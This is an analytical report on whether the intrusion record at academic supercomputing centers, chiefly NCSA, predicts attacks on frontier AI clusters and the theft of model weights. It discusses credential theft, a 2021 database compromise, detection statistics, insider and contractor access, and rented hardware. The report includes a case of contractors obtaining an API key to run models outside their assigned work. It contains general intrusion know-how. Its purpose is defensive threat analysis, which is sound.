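# What intrusions into academic supercomputers do and do not predict about threats to frontier AI clusters

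## HPC centers and frontier AI clusters: the parts they share

A high-performance computing (HPC) center runs a supercomputer that researchers from many institutions share. Most HPC centers are academic or public. The companies that develop the most capable AI models own or rent similarly built machines, called frontier AI clusters. A frontier AI cluster has thousands of servers with accelerator chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), linked by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together.

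Attackers have broken into HPC centers for decades, and some centers have published incident reports. Those reports, together with datasets and studies of such break-ins, make up the intrusion record. AI companies have disclosed much less about attacks on their own clusters. Whether the intrusion record can be used to forecast those attacks depends first on how much HPC systems and AI clusters have in common.

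### One job at an HPC center

A climate scientist who wants to run a simulation connects from her office over SSH (Secure Shell, the standard protocol for remote command-line access) to a login node, the server that users reach before their jobs go to the rest of the machine. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places the login node in the only one of a system's four zones that connects directly to outside networks. Many centers run data transfer nodes alongside it for moving large files in and out, and web portals for users who prefer not to type commands.

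The login node is too small to run the simulation, so the scientist writes a short script and submits it to the scheduler, commonly a program called Slurm. The script lists the program's name, the number of servers it needs and the time it should take. The scheduler holds the job in a queue until enough servers are free, then starts it. The scheduler runs on management servers that ordinary users cannot log in to.

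Those servers are the compute nodes. A center may have a few or tens of thousands. They typically run Linux, and some have no disk of their own. A fast network such as InfiniBand or Slingshot connects them and lets one node read and write another's memory directly, which can bypass the operating system and its protections. The simulation reads its input from a parallel file system such as Lustre and writes its results there. The file system spreads files over many storage servers and presents them to the compute nodes as a single store. Some centers delete old files from this store on a schedule, so the scientist moves what she wants to keep to slower long-term storage or copies it home.

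She shares the machine with other users throughout. She can see their commands and jobs on the login node, and their files sit on the same storage as hers. Guo and colleagues note that often only file permissions and the operating system's rules keep users apart.

### A training run on a frontier AI cluster

A cluster runs language model training like any other large job. The model consists of billions of numbers. At each step, the GPUs process a batch of text, calculate how every number should change to improve the model's predictions, and exchange the results over the fast network before the next step begins. For example, the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes in detail six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Pre-training, the stage that takes most of the computing, ran for 450,000 steps on the largest model, and each step processed about 33.5 million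 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The scientist from the HPC center would recognize most of the equipment. The K2 Team ran its jobs through Slurm on nodes with eight GPUs each, connected by InfiniBand, in a fleet shared with other work. The team releases everything it makes, so its practices are weak evidence about secretive companies, but Meta has described much the same arrangement. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes "leaning into" the HPC stack on two clusters of about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs. Meta's researchers submit scripts to Slurm and keep their home directories on a network file system. InfiniBand carries the traffic between GPUs, and a separate Ethernet network handles storage and scheduling. Meta chose the HPC stack for its mature tools, which let it build the clusters in a year and a half.

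These two clusters ran many jobs rather than one giant model. The larger one received about 7,200 jobs a day. Across both, jobs on 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of the total and used 12% of the GPU resources. Many people submitted code to these shared machines, much as they do at an HPC center, though here they all worked for or with one company.

OpenAI's design departs further from the academic pattern. According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), its research supercomputers run on Microsoft's Azure cloud and use Kubernetes to schedule and supervise containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. Staff connect through a virtual private network and authenticate with Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, which checks for anomalous logins. An internal service called AccessManager controls what each person can access, and its grants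 for sensitive resources expire. An intruder at an HPC center usually wants an account on the login node, while an intruder in a cloud design like OpenAI's would want a signed-in identity with the right permissions, which may give direct access to storage.

Academic and commercial machines can't be reliably told apart by whether they use Slurm or Kubernetes. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a single developer with a Slurm-based scheduler on one cluster of 2,288 GPUs, a Kubernetes-based scheduler on another of 2,416, and a shared parallel file system of the kind academic centers use. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU production cluster that runs training inside container sessions under a scheduler built for GPUs. The NIST guide names both Kubernetes and Slurm as schedulers for HPC systems and treats containers as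 a normal part of them. Networks also vary. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models over a form of Ethernet that supports the same direct memory access as InfiniBand, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Anyone applying a lesson from one site to another therefore has to check how the second site is set up.

A larger difference appears once training ends. When a simulation finishes, its nodes go to the next user, but an AI company keeps its finished model running on inference servers. These servers hold the weights, the company's most valuable asset, in GPU memory while processing requests from customers the company doesn't know. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reports OpenAI's view that models have to be reachable online to be useful, and that this exposes them to attack.

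Research clusters also run inference. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that succeeded, so the model has to run while it learns. Some of those tasks involve writing and executing code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after a security incident the company paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then required stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written code. HPC centers have long experience with users who run untested programs, but little with programs that write and run new ones on their own initiative.

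### Weights and checkpoints

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they are stored as ordinary files. The largest K2 model has about 379 billion weights at two bytes each, so it takes up 758 gigabytes and would fit on a one-terabyte laptop drive. The K2 team also publishes compressed builds of its models, which take less space because they store the weights less precisely.

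A checkpoint is a snapshot of a training run, saved so that the run can resume after a failure. It contains the model's weights at that point and the optimizer state, which consists of running statistics that the training procedure keeps for each weight. Resuming training requires both, but running the model requires only the weights.

Developers save checkpoints often because large machines frequently break. *SHIFT* (2025), a study of network faults, explains that all the GPUs work in lockstep, so one failed chip, network card or cable can stall the whole job and lose everything computed since the last checkpoint. Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint roughly every 250 steps, or some 1,800 over the pre-training of its largest model. It later deleted most of them, usually keeping one every 5,000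 steps, or about ninety. A scheduled job also copied completed checkpoints out of the cluster to Amazon S3, a commercial cloud storage service.

By the middle of a training run, the weights exist in several places. The live copy is split across the memory of many GPUs, none of which holds the whole model. Complete copies are stored on the shared file system and, if the developer keeps backups elsewhere, in cloud storage. More copies are made later. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for search, tool use and other domains, and merged them into one. A company that serves a model to many customers loads a full set of weights onto each of many groups of inference servers. A thief needs only one good copy, though an early checkpoint is worth less than the final release candidate because it is only partly trained.

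To address this concern, OpenAI in 2024 kept research weights in cloud storage accounts connected to its environment by private links, and required more than one person to approve access.

One copy of the weights is enough to run a model because running it is arithmetic. The software turns the input into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed order, and reads off the next token, all without the developer's involvement. *FIRST* (2025) describes how the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, an HPC center, serves language models that others have published. The center needed the model files, some GPUs in its Sophia cluster, and the freely available program vLLM. By the time the paper was written, users had sent about 4.1 million single interactive requests.

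Holding a trained model in memory takes fewer GPUs than training it. The K2 Team needed a cluster to train its largest model, but one node of the type it used has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for the model's full weights with a third of the memory left over.

To run a stolen copy of a company's secret model, a thief would also need to know its architecture, meaning how the layers fit together, and have code that implements it. The names and sizes of the arrays in a weights file reveal much of this, and the rest may well be in the same storage. Encrypted files are useless without the key, but the chips that run the model need the weights in readable form, so the company must still guard the key and the machines that use it.

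### When a past attack predicts a future one

The parts that HPC centers and frontier AI clusters share make a comparison reasonable, but running Slurm at both does not mean that the same people will attack both, or for the same reasons. A past pattern of attack on HPC centers predicts a future one on AI clusters when the conditions that produced it exist at both. Applying this test requires identifying what made the attack possible at the HPC center and what made it worth the attacker's effort, then checking whether the same conditions exist at the AI cluster.

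Reused passwords can expose both academic supercomputers and frontier AI clusters. If a scientist uses the same password for an online forum and a supercomputer, someone who steals the forum's user list can try that password at the login node. *Defining a Comprehensive Threat Model for High Performance Computational Clusters* (Mogilevsky, Lee and Yurcik, 2018), from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications and the University of Illinois, lists stolen login information as an entry point. The paper is dated 2018 but cites nothing later than 2005. The attack works because people reuse passwords and because some logins accept a password as sufficient proof of identity. Neither condition is specific to supercomputers or the science run on them. OpenAI names the compromise of employee accounts among the risks that AccessManager is meant to reduce.

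Intrusions into academic supercomputers give reason to expect that attackers will try stolen passwords against AI companies. OpenAI states in its security terms for customers that signing in to its identity provider requires more than one factor, such as a password plus a code or a hardware key, so a reused password alone is not enough. The academic record therefore gives reason to expect these attempts to succeed only where a contractor's account, forgotten server or rented machine still accepts a password alone.

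Mogilevsky and colleagues also listed what an attacker might want from a cluster: login data, users' job data, system logs, the scheduler, storage, the internal network, computing cycles and network packets. An intruder could use the machine to crack passwords, or its disks to distribute pirated software. Nothing on the list resembles model weights, which are very expensive to produce and work for whoever holds the file. Centers of that period had no such file, so intruders had no motive to steal one. The absence of weight thefts from the intrusion record of those years is therefore no evidence that weight theft is rare or difficult.

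HPC centers have always held things worth stealing. The NIST guide mentions sensitive research data, intellectual property and patient health information. Where an intruder has gone after such files, the route taken through the machine may well also work on a frontier AI cluster, because the file systems and permissions are similar. The motive is less comparable, because a research dataset usually takes an expert to use and loses much of its value to a thief once the results are published, while stolen weights can be used the same day.

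The answer could also change. In NIST's newest security guidance for HPC systems, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) include AI training among the systems' uses and cite the protection of AI models as a reason to secure them. Argonne already stores model weights on its systems, but only for models that anyone can download, so nobody needs to break in to get them. If a center began to train or host an unpublished model of real commercial or military value, its experience with intrusions would become evidence about threats to frontier AI clusters.

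The company half of the test is harder to apply because outsiders can rarely confirm that a cause is present there. OpenAI described its 2024 account as giving "high-level details" and deliberately left out how it detects intruders. Two years later, the company was removing potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and cutting back standing privileges (permissions that people or programs hold all the time), so parts of that account are out of date. For many attack patterns, the academic record supports at most a conditional forecast that if an AI cluster still has the weakness that let intruders into an HPC center, someone is likely to use it.

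## What the record of supercomputer intrusions contains

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is probably the most detailed published account of break-ins at an HPC center. It draws on two collections of files from the security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Such teams rarely let researchers study their files. NCSA housed the Blue Waters supercomputer and now runs another, DeltaAI. It has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine.

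One collection is a log of 115,617,526 alerts that Zeek, the program that monitors the center's network traffic, produced between April 2018 and July 2022. The other consists of 227 reports that NCSA's analysts wrote after successful attacks between January 2002 and March 2022. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it seriously disrupted the center's systems or left evidence of a compromise or a data leak. Eleven of the reports fall within the period the alert log covers.

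### What the alerts measure

Zeek raises an alert when traffic matches one of the team's rules, for example when an outside address tries to connect to hundreds of machines in a row. Until August 2020, it raised about 134,000 alerts a day. The log has a gap from then until December 2020, by which time NCSA had a router that automatically blocked addresses that triggered certain alerts. After the gap, Zeek averaged about 25,000 alerts a day.

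Yang and colleagues sorted the 14,429,534 alerts of the later period by cause. About 49% had innocent causes, such as the center's own vulnerability scans or a test by a security firm it had hired. Another 27% came from failed attacks, nearly all of them scans. The researchers could not explain 24%, and they say some of these may have come from attacks they missed. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%.

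That last percentage covers only the later period, not all 115.6 million alerts. One of the three successful attacks in those twenty months produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and the other two produced 13 between them. Without that one attack, the share would have been about one alert in a million. The percentage shows how much irrelevant material analysts have to search through, but it doesn't measure the rate of intrusion.

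The failed attacks came from 721,169 addresses in 223 countries and regions, and about three-quarters were active on only one day. The most persistent address, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of NCSA's own team had set up and not documented. Of the addresses that connected often enough to test, two-thirds showed the regular timing of automated programs. Scanning on this scale mostly reflects having machines on the public internet, so an AI company should expect the same at any address it exposes, regardless of what systems are behind it.

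### Twenty years of successful attacks

The 227 incident reports are free text, so two researchers read all of them and coded what they found. The analysts had worked out how the attacker got in for 178 attacks and what the attacker did afterwards for 203. Attackers most often got in by logging in with a real user's credentials, which were usually stolen. Malware and software exploits were the next most common methods. Once inside, intruders most often took control of servers. Some stole more credentials, scanned other networks or flooded them with traffic.

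An older NCSA article, *Cyber cowboys* (Jewett, 2014), fits this ranking. It reported that 80% of the center's incident response had gone to compromised credentials, although that figure measures the team's effort, not the number of attacks.

Some techniques have lasted for the whole period. Cao, Kalbarczyk and Iyer (2024), in *Security Testbed for Preempting Attacks against Supercomputing Infrastructure*, looked for repeated patterns in more than 200 NCSA incidents. They report that in 137 of them the attacker downloaded source code over an unencrypted connection, compiled it as a kernel module (code that runs inside the core of the operating system) and erased the traces. NCSA first saw this in 2002 and was still seeing it in 2024. The count of 137 is hard to reconcile with another in the same paper, where the most frequent sequence of alerts appears only 14 times, so the paper is better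 evidence that the technique is old and persistent than that it features in 60% of attacks. AI clusters typically run Linux too, so an intruder who had gained administrator rights on one could try the same technique there.

NCSA averaged about eleven successful attacks a year over the two decades, but fewer than three a year from April 2018. In 2010 and 2011, NCSA had improved its logging and monitoring, hired more security staff and introduced two-factor login. In their paper, Yang and colleagues treat the later decline only as a correlation, because attackers may also have changed their habits, but in their conference slides they credit the new defences. Of the 227 attacks, 216 happened before April 2018, many of them against defences that NCSA has since replaced.

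Detection times also improved. Only 96 reports give the dates of both the start of the attack and its discovery, and in 63 of those (66%) the team found the attack on the day it began. Before 2011, some attacks went unnoticed for more than 300 days. Since then, the team has found almost all the attacks with both dates on the first day. Investigations take much longer, lasting 53 days on average and 253 at most for the 28 attacks after 2016 with usable dates.

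The 66% figure covers only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. It leaves out any intruder who escaped notice altogether, so it is not the chance that a new intruder would be caught within a day.

### The eleven recent attacks

Yang and colleagues could compare the incident reports with the alert log for the attacks between 2018 and 2022. In seven of the eleven attacks, the intruder used an existing account. The researchers classed two others under vulnerabilities. Another attack used an open port to bounce traffic at a victim elsewhere, and in the remaining one, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which broke the center's rules.

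| Way in | What followed | Relevant alerts | All alerts that day | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised account | Credential leak | 0 | 55,499 | A user |
| Compromised account | Scanning | 22 | 163,878 | Zeek |
| Compromised account | Data leak | 0 | 82,959 | Another party or tool |
| Compromised account | Spam | Log missing | 97,545 | Zeek |
| Previously unknown flaw | Scanning | 18 | 124,154 | Zeek |
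| Compromised account | Outbound SSH connections | Log missing | Log missing | Zeek |
| Compromised account | Phishing | 0 | 134,847 | A user |
| Compromised account | Cryptocurrency mining | 0 | 31,438 | Another party or tool |
| Open port | Reflected denial-of-service attack | 12 | 17,946 | Zeek |
| Database login | Scanning | 1,101 | 17,839 | Zeek |
| Internal account | Cryptocurrency mining | 1 | 24,921 | Zeek |

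Zeek's alerts led the team to seven of the eleven attacks but did not help with the other four. The difference was mainly how much unusual traffic the intruder generated. Scanning thousands of machines from a stolen account generates a lot, but an intruder who logs in as a researcher and takes a few credentials or meeting notes generates very little. NCSA's real users also log in from all over the world, so a foreign login does not stand out. After the first mining case, the team wrote a rule to detect mining, and it caught the second.

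Eleven cases are too few for percentages to mean much, but both attacks that ended in a leak got past the network alerts, and those two most resemble the theft of a secret. Zeek is only one of NCSA's tools, and the alert log omits those that watch individual machines, so the center's monitoring covered more than the table shows.

### The database compromise of November 2021

The incident behind the 1,101 alerts began on November 9, 2021, when someone tried and failed to connect to several NCSA machines on different ports, the numbered channels on which programs accept connections. At 3:42 the next morning, the attacker reached a server running PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, and logged in with a database username that had no password. Two minutes later, the attacker downloaded three files to the server, at least one of them malicious.

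Zeek raised no alert during the break-in itself. The first came at 3:44, when the server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. Over the next three and a half hours, the attacker used the server to make 1,069 login attempts at outside websites, all with the same username and password, to scan 110 blocks of addresses, and to guess SSH passwords over 5,164 connections. The attacker also probed at least 35 other machines inside NCSA until the router blocked the scan.

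A typical machine at the center sets off 0.14 alerts in four hours, and this one set off 1,100. Even so, it stayed online until 7:11, when an analyst recognized the attack and disconnected the machine. The delay fits the other reports, in which more attacks begin outside the team's working hours than within them and discoveries peak between eight and ten in the morning. By six that evening the team had blocked outside access to PostgreSQL on certain servers. The team did not have a copy of the compromised server to examine until December 23.

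Yang and colleagues searched the 2021 connection logs for the attacker's address and found that it had scanned NCSA on five days about a month before the break-in. The scans covered at least 175 machines, including the one the attacker later entered, and raised five alerts. NCSA was receiving about 25,000 alerts a day, and nobody had reason to single out those five. The researchers add that an intruder who stayed quiet after getting in might have been hard to detect.

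Cao and colleagues describe what is probably the same attack. They don't state the year, but the date, the time of the download and the port all match. They report that a decoy database on NCSA's network had caught similar ransomware twelve days earlier. That ransomware collected the SSH keys stored on its victim and used them to copy itself to every machine the victim was known to connect to. Yang and colleagues don't mention ransomware, and they group the case with the vulnerabilities although they trace its cause to a missing password. If two teams with access to the same center's files can label one well-documented attack differently, small differences between categories in the wider record don't deserve much weight.

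The case applies to AI companies about as well as any. The attacker needed a database open to the internet and an account without a password, and any organization can make those mistakes. The attacker seems to have taken over whatever machine they could get into and used it to look for more. An AI company that left a similar server exposed should expect a similar attacker. We can't tell from this case how an attacker seeking one particular file would behave.

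### Who is missing from the record

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is biased. It comes from one center, and much of that center's network is open by design so that researchers elsewhere can reach the machines, whereas most companies block outsiders with a strict firewall. *Dynamic Factor Graphs for Attack Preemption* (Cao, Kalbarczyk and Iyer, 2025) similarly contrasts HPC systems, which have shared file systems and high trust among users, with cloud services, which isolate customers and grant few permissions by default. A company that trains models in the cloud, as OpenAI does, may therefore face a different mix of attacks.

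The reports cover only the attacks that NCSA discovered, which is a more serious bias for this comparison. The team tended to notice intruders who disrupted something, used a lot of computing time or attacked other networks. An intruder with a valid login could have copied a few files and left without prompting a report, and anyone trying to steal model weights would want to work that way.

Several of the best-known studies draw on incidents at NCSA. *Analysis of Credential Stealing Attacks in an Open Networked Environment* covers five years of incidents across 5,000 machines there. Its incidents probably overlap with those of Yang and of Cao, so agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent studies would be. *Credential wars*, a 2011 talk by Sharma and Krous, provides a second view, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It described intruders who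 logged in with stolen SSH credentials, gained administrator rights and collected more credentials. This resembles what happened at NCSA, but Sharma had also worked on the NCSA study of credential theft, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

Few other centers have published anything comparable. Much of what outsiders know about intrusions at those centers comes from incidents too disruptive to hide, such as the 2020 intrusions that forced European supercomputers offline, or from unconfirmed claims, such as the one about a data theft in Tianjin. A center would gain little by announcing a theft that caused no visible disruption.

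### The closed parts of NCSA

The record is more than a history of petty crime on a campus network, though. In 2014 NCSA's head of cybersecurity told Jewett that academic centers "don't deal in money or government secrets". Ten years later, Yang and colleagues wrote that NCSA also runs government and military applications. The center uses closed segments of its network for health data and for controlled government information that it handles with national laboratories.

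In those segments the security team recorded more sophisticated attacks. Intruders exploited zero-days, flaws for which no fix exists yet, to escalate their privileges from an ordinary account to administrator rights. They also moved laterally toward national laboratories, using one compromised machine or account to reach others.

This is the best evidence in the NCSA study that capable attackers take an interest in academic centers. It is also evidence that such attackers are sometimes detected, since the team caught at least some of them. But Yang and colleagues cover the subject in only part of a sentence, and they don't say how many such incidents there were, when they happened, who was responsible or whether anything was stolen. The direction of movement suggests that some intruders may have valued NCSA more for its connections than for its contents. AI companies are also connected to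 cloud providers, contractors and customers, and an attacker might use any of these connections in the same way.

Sophisticated attacks matter out of proportion to their number because the costs of security incidents vary so widely. *An Empirical Analysis of Cyber Security Incidents at a Large Organization* examined about sixty thousand incidents over six years and found that their costs followed a power law in the upper range. Under a power law, most incidents cost little while a few cost many times the average, and the worst incident so far is a poor guide to how bad a future one could be. A related paper, *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016), describes an internet company that needed more than five expert engineers for a week, or about 250 hours, to fix a single flaw, the Heartbleed bug of 2014. The theft of a frontier model would lie far out in the upper range,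 about which hundreds of ordinary incidents provide little information.

### How much an absence can prove

Two calculations show how much one can infer when something is absent from the record. Their inputs are assumed for illustration, so they don't estimate real rates.

Suppose an event, such as the theft of a very valuable file, never occurred in NCSA's 227 compromises. It could still be possible, but rare enough not to have happened in that many compromises. If each compromise independently has a probability *p* of the event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^227. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/227, or 1.3% per compromise.

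The bound depends on which compromises are counted. Analysts established the consequences of only 203 attacks, and counting only those raises the bound to about 1.5%. If only the eleven attacks since 2018 resemble present conditions, the bound is about 24%. The NCSA studies don't identify any compromises of machines that held secret frontier model weights, so they provide no bound for the theft of such weights. The 1.3% bound applies only to targets similar to those NCSA had.

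If thieves had secretly copied the weights of five models, and each theft independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 59% chance (0.9^5) that nobody outside had heard of any of them.

The absence of reported thefts is some evidence that none occurred, because there would certainly be no reports if there had been no thefts. Suppose someone initially considers zero thefts and five thefts equally likely, then hears of none. If each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, the probability of zero thefts would rise from 50% to about 63%. If each had a 50% chance, it would rise to about 97%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how often companies detect and disclose thefts, and outsiders have no good figure for either.

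## Who is allowed to use the machine

In seven of the eleven recent attacks at NCSA, the intruder used an existing account. Every account is therefore a possible way in for an attacker, and an operator that knows its users well is more likely to notice an impostor. HPC centers give accounts to thousands of people they don't employ, while AI companies give them mainly to their own staff. But AI companies also depend on contractors and rented hardware, and they now let large numbers of AI agents work on their systems.

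### Seventeen thousand outside users

NCSA has about 1,900 active users for each of its nine security staff. *CAUDIT* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the center had about 5,970 legitimate remote logins a day in the late 2010s. The center also recorded an average of 875,491 attempts a day to guess login details, or 147 for every legitimate login.

The password guesses are easier to detect. NCSA collected them with a decoy that answers for 65,536 internet addresses where the center runs no real servers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in there, so the team can treat every attempt as hostile. A thief who already has a researcher's password is harder to find, because that login appears among the 5,970 logins.

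If a rule for spotting unusual logins wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate ones, it would produce about 60 false alarms a day, or nearly 22,000 a year. NCSA had seven attacks through existing accounts in about four years, fewer than two a year. Even if the rule caught every attack, analysts would have to dismiss more than 10,000 false alarms for each one.

A center can't easily make such a rule more precise because it knows little about the computers its users connect from. A visiting physicist may log in from a personal laptop on a hotel network or from a server at another university. The center doesn't manage either machine, so it can't install monitoring software or check for the latest security fixes.

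The users' work is just as varied. Many of them write their own programs or download other people's source code, then compile it into a form the machine can run. In an ordinary week, a researcher might compile an unfamiliar program, run it on a thousand processors and send several terabytes of results to another institution. If an HPC center allowed only approved programs, as a bank can for its tellers, it would shut out much of the research it exists to support.

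An intrusion that NCSA discovered in April 2018 shows how letting users compile their own code helps an attacker. A researcher reported that connections from a shared NCSA machine to Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, were failing. The security team then found that someone had been using the researcher's account from suspicious addresses for two weeks. The intruder had downloaded source code and compiled it on the machine, as the center's users do every day, but this code was a doctored version of SSH.

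Cao and colleagues think the password probably leaked from a computer in the United Kingdom, which the researcher had used to reach NCSA that March. Attackers had compromised the British computer as early as February 2017. NCSA had no control over it and could only alert its administrator, who confirmed the break-in.

An AI company can avoid part of this problem by issuing every employee a laptop and refusing connections from any other device. This would block logins from unknown machines, which are normal at NCSA. The company can also check with an employee's manager when a login comes from an unexpected city.

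These measures do less to define normal behavior after login. AI researchers also write new code, start large jobs and move large files every day. On a cluster as busy as Meta's, a rule that flagged unfamiliar programs would probably raise many false alarms too. A company that strictly controls its devices should therefore find it easier than an academic center does to judge where a login comes from, but it may well still struggle to judge what a user is running.

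### How many people can reach the weights

Research staff on a frontier AI cluster need access to submit jobs and read checkpoints, while infrastructure administrators need access to maintain the scheduler, storage and login system. There are usually far fewer administrators than researchers, but one administrator's account may give access to almost everything, as it would at an HPC center.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, less than a third of NCSA's user count. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports the figure from the company's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. The total presumably includes lawyers, recruiters and sales staff who have no reason to use a training cluster.

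Neither number measures how many people could copy the most valuable files. Most of NCSA's 17,000 users can't read one another's private data, and most of Anthropic's employees may have no access to model weights. It would be more useful to know how many accounts can read a complete set of weights, alone or with a colleague's approval. Developers have published rules about this access, but a public count is hard to find.

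OpenAI's 2024 account, for example, describes approval by more than one person but doesn't give the number of people who could ask for it. In an earlier version of its scaling policy, quoted in the LessWrong post *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, Anthropic divided insiders into two groups. The first was people who had access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access, and the second was everyone else. Anthropic promised protection against basic threats from the second group, but it put the first group, which it called sophisticated insiders, outside the scope of that security level. The size of the first group would therefore have been important for judging the policy.

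Other developers' commitments are no more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one commitment to "strong access controls" and internal compartmentalization, and scores it zero for quantitative security thresholds. Some developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

A rough calculation from NCSA's figures shows why it would help to know how many people can reach a model's weights. NCSA had seven attacks through existing accounts in four years among about 17,000 users, or roughly one a year for every 10,000 users. If a company's employees lost control of their accounts at the same rate and 5,300 of them could reach the weights, the company should expect an intruder to take over one of those accounts about once every two years. With only 100 such employees, it should expect this about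 once a century.

The rate includes only the attacks that NCSA discovered, and the center's user numbers may have changed over those years. More importantly, it mostly reflects attackers who took whatever account they could get. Someone who wanted a particular model would try to find out who the 100 people were and concentrate on them, so the once-a-century figure would no longer apply. Restricting access is still worthwhile, because it leaves the attacker fewer people to target and the company fewer to protect.

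### Contractors and outside evaluators

Contractors often need to use a model but don't need its files. AI companies hire them through data-labelling vendors to write prompts and rate the answers, sometimes in very large volumes. The title of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives one indication of the scale.

The article also describes a case of misuse in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The route stayed open for several weeks until someone outside Anthropic alerted the company in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors didn't take any weights or customer data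 or enter the company's core networks.

Like the contractors, an insider who mined cryptocurrency at NCSA used some legitimate access for purposes nobody had approved, though on a smaller scale. The academic record is therefore a fair guide to this kind of misuse, although the contractors gained the use of a model and the insider gained computing time.

AI companies have also begun to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic plans to embed people from several organizations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Separately, it let the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) interview its researchers and review sensitive data, including test scores for unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown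 Calls* (2026) describes that arrangement but does not suggest that METR could copy model weights.

Outside evaluators may improve safety, and an AI company will have far fewer of them than an HPC center has visiting researchers. But their employers, rather than the company, may manage their laptops and passwords, which is a familiar problem at academic centers. The company can avoid it by lending evaluators its own equipment, which would be impractical for a center with 17,000 users.

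Anthropic doesn't assume that everyone with an account is trustworthy. In its S-1, the company warns of insiders with system access and of people who might get hired under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### Rented clusters

A scientist can apply for time at NCSA, but a stranger can't apply for time on Anthropic's training cluster. The common contrast between open academic networks and closed corporate ones is therefore reasonable as a description of who may submit a job, though it is less accurate about who controls the hardware.

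Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, plus up to $86 billion with the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That makes at least six providers, and several of them, including Google and SpaceXAI, develop competing models.

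Each provider has employees who install servers, replace broken parts and update the low-level software that starts the machines. Anthropic doesn't hire these people and may not know who they are. Their jobs don't require permission to read the weights, but some of them can physically reach machines that hold the weights or change the low-level software those machines run. A provider can reduce this risk with encryption, supervised repairs and records of what its staff do. Outsiders can do little to check how well any of the six providers does this.

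The providers also have good reasons to be careful. A theft from one customer could drive away the others, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) notes that some of Anthropic's suppliers are its investors or will be after the share sale. A company that trains on its own hardware needs to trust fewer outsiders, but it must do all this security work itself.

It is unclear from the contracts whether Anthropic shares hardware with its providers' other customers. A developer that leases a whole data center may have the servers to itself. A smaller one that rents a few hundred GPUs for a month may get machines that another customer used the day before, and may keep its files on a shared storage service. Even when a developer has dedicated servers, other customers may use the same login system and management network.

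Cloud tenants normally have stronger barriers between them than the users of an HPC center do. An intruder at NCSA could easily see other users' activity, but that is a poor guide to what one cloud tenant could learn about another. The academic record is more useful for judging risks to the shared services around the servers, where one stolen administrator account could affect many customers at once. Anyone assessing a rented cluster would need to know which of those services the tenants share.

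### Machines that serve both worlds

Some HPC centers serve companies as well as academics. NCSA built a cluster called iForge for its industry partners. The intruders of April 2018 logged in to it with credentials they had stolen from researchers and tried to become administrators, but the stolen accounts didn't have the necessary rights.

Cao and colleagues report nothing to suggest that the intruders were looking for company secrets. The intruders also tried to reach Fermilab, so they were probably trying the accounts on every system that might accept them. Their route is still relevant to AI companies. iForge served private firms, but people with iForge accounts also used an academic machine, and a password stolen there worked on both. Any restricted cluster is similarly exposed if its users enter the same password on a less secure system.

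Companies have since brought their own models to public machines. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at Los Alamos and two other US national laboratories. Later that year the US government launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models and includes AI companies as partners.

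An arrangement like the one at Los Alamos puts a company's unpublished weights on a government supercomputer with a user population closer to that of an HPC center. The recorded intrusions have not involved files of this kind. A scientist can send questions to the model without permission to read its files, so the number of users alone doesn't determine how exposed the weights are. The laboratory's administrators are a more direct concern, because the company has to trust them as it would a cloud provider's staff.

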